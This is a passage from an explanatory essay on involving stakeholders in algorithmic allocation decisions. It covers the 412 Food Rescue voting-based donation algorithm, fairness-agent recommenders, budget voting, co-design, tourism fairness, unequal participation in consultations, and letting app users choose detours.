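Researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens, on an algorithm for allocating donations. Volunteers drive the food to food pantries, shelters and other organisations. Staff dispatchers chose who got each donation, often for convenience, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so it tends to miss the people who need the food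 most. The new algorithm had to balance need against distance, much as a trade-off weight would.

The method had four steps:

1. Participants said which factors should matter, such as travel time, poverty and how recently an organisation had received food.
2. Each participant repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, and a program learned a model of that person's judgement. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and then picked whichever model represented them better.
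3. For each donation, every model ranked all the possible recipients. A Borda count, which awards points for each place on a list, combined the rankings.
4. A dispatcher saw the top twelve, with an explanation of how each group's models had ranked them, and made the final decision.

The 23 people who took part at first were employees of the charity, donors, volunteers and staff of the organisations that received the food. Fifteen completed the sessions, which were spread over a year. They also discussed how much each group's vote should count, and nearly all wanted the charity's employees to have the most influence. *WeBuildAI* reports that on average they gave the employees 46 percent of the votes, the recipient organisations 24, the volunteers 19 and the donors 11. Each of the three employees therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the five people from recipient organisations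 who finished the study had about five.

In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants thought it was fair, largely because so many groups had helped to build it, and several sympathised more with the charity after trying to make its decisions themselves. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food. This was also useful, because she could now argue with them about it.

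A model can also misrepresent the person it votes for. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that models in this project predicted people's choices between two recipients with roughly 90 percent accuracy, after many participants had answered up to 100 questions each. One participant rejected a model with 90 percent accuracy in favour of his own written rule, which matched only 76 percent of his choices. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his answers to individual cases.

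The charity now uses a tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which grew partly out of the work with the university. According to Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't received anything for a while. It leaves out local levels of food insecurity because the data have gaps, although all the participants had wanted more food to go where poverty was higher. The company's account mentions no voting by stakeholders, so the participants' models don't appear to have a vote in the tool.

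### Agents, budgets and missing options

Robin Burke, Nicholas Mattei and others proposed a related design in 2022, in which the voters represent fairness goals instead of people. Each goal has a software agent that tracks how well the system has been meeting it. When a user arrives, the system decides which agents will influence the recommendations, favouring goals that it has recently fallen short on and that suit this user. It then uses a voting rule to combine the agents' rankings with the ordinary recommendations. On a lending site such as Kiva, an agent for a neglected region might gain influence until more lenders had seen borrowers from that region, and then lose it.

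The design can keep several goals in balance over time, which a fixed λ can't. The researchers have tried it on recorded data. But someone must still decide which goals get an agent and what counts as falling short. *Recommending With, Not For* reports that Kiva's employees expressed a wide range of ideas about fairness in interviews. A voting rule can combine those ideas only after someone has turned each one into a formula, which may lose some of the meaning.

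People can also vote on the weights. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for citizens to divide a public budget. Before an algorithm allocates the money, they vote online on how much should follow individual votes and how much should depend on projects' expected impact in various fields. They also set the weight of each field. Residents could choose a λ for a travel app in much the same way. Voting on general weights before seeing the results makes it harder to rig the weights for a favourite project.

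*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems that combine components from many groups. Each group's component could rank the options, and a Borda count could combine the rankings. The researchers emphasise that they did not implement collective governance, and they assembled and ran the systems themselves. They also mention weighting decisions by how much each group contributed, which would give the most power to groups with the most data and skill.

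In all these methods, people choose among options that somebody else has defined. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines algorithms that assign pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. Parents can rank the schools on a form, for example, but they can't use it to ask for better ones. Similarly, residents who vote on which district should receive tourists can't vote for fewer tourists.

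### Designing the system together

Ekstrand and colleagues want people to take part before anyone has settled the options. They describe a scale of involvement. At the low end, designers ask people for their opinions. Further up, people contribute to decisions and then help guide the design. At the top, they have an equal say in the project's aims and results. Many AI projects offer a single workshop about a finished prototype, which is far from an equal say.

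Under full co-design, users, providers and others would help decide whether anyone needs a recommender at all. They would then help choose which data it uses, what it rewards, who can opt out, and whether tests show it is ready to launch. In one example, Ekstrand and colleagues describe teachers who struggled to find suitable free texts for their pupils with ordinary search engines. They think teachers should help lead the design of a better tool, including its measures of success, because teachers know what works in a classroom.

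Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to develop much of what their proposal needs, including ways for people without technical training to judge a recommender's performance. They expect it to start with small systems, since no workshop could represent all the users and sellers of a global platform. They also recognise that it conflicts with profit. Few companies are likely to let sellers and neighbours block a launch, because doing so would mean giving up a good deal of control. A group of artists that builds a recommender for its own work would have less to lose.

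Tourism planners have more experience of sharing decisions. Müllner and colleagues compared tourism management with computer science and found that the fields differ in procedure as well as in definitions. Tourism researchers cared about who gained from a decision and also about *procedural fairness*, meaning whether people had a proper part in making it. The tourism publications describe, for instance, local businesses helping to plan tourism in fragile areas and groups with opposed interests negotiating over national parks. In computer science, the review's only example of inclusive decision-making was a method of aggregating stakeholders' interests.

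The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The review covers 44 publications from a single database search, and a paper about an algorithm naturally contains more formulas than one about a national park. Tourism research also does not guarantee success. Some of the publications report that communities with a right to benefit from tourism still gained little because they lacked capital and business skills.

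Müllner and colleagues suggest that workshops should define what fairness means in a place, and that programmers should then look for a way to measure it. But that measure can work against what the workshop decided. Müllner and colleagues give the example of turning the aim of reducing overtourism into a rule against favouring popular places. That rule might send visitors to an unpopular street where residents had asked for quiet nights. Residents would therefore need to see the results and be able to change the measure, as well as attend the first workshop.

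### Who turns up to the meeting

Consultation tends to favour people who are already organised. Hotel owners have an association and a lobbyist, while a cleaner who works nights may never hear about the meeting. This can happen even with careful researchers, as in the Pittsburgh study, which recruited volunteers through the charity's email list. All but one of the initial participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who eat the donated food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, who rarely knew how the deliveries worked, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The staff may have represented them well, but nobody could check this against the clients' own views.

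One reply is that the organisers can choose participants differently. They could draw names by lot, pay people properly, offer childcare and reserve places for those who seldom come. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit minority participants directly next. A lottery wouldn't reach everyone, since people can refuse, but it would stop an association from filling the room with its own members.

Another reply is that private decisions may be worse. A hotel association that can dominate a public meeting can also get a private meeting with the platform or the mayor, and the cleaner won't be invited. A public process leaves a record of who attended and what they wanted. This is a good reason to prefer consultation to secret decisions, but it doesn't show that a badly attended meeting represents the city.

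People without an organisation can also build one. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes Turkopticon, a tool that lets low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk support one another and rate the people who hire them. Through it, scattered workers gained some of the advantages of being organised without waiting for the company to invite them.

*The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when organisers keep consulting people without tangible results. A cleaner with two jobs will probably give up before a lobbyist does, so empty consultation worsens the imbalance in who takes part. An operator should therefore state at the start which decisions are open, and afterwards show what the consultation changed. If it has already fixed λ, it should say so instead of holding a consultation.

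### Leaving it to each user

The simplest answer might be to let each user decide. Users bear the loss, and they know whether they are on a leisurely drive or on the way to hospital. If the app asks before adding three minutes to a trip, a driver who agrees can't object that the delay was illegitimate. People who disagree about the goal can choose different settings, so they don't have to settle the question by a vote.

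Letting each user choose works well for sacrifices that people can make one at a time, but it leaves the neighbour's interests entirely dependent on the user's goodwill. It would be odd to let each driver decide whether children on a side street should have a safe crossing. Individual choice also rewards people who leave the effort to others. On a route like Pigou's bridge, every driver who accepts the detour makes the bridge faster for those who refuse, and those who accept may tire of doing so.

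Users have a much stronger claim to decide what they give up themselves than what they impose on others. An app can respect that claim by letting drivers refuse a detour meant only to save other drivers a few seconds. Where the harm to others is serious, a public authority can openly set a limit after hearing from people on both sides. If a council closes a residential street to through traffic and puts up a sign, no setting in the app should route drivers through it.
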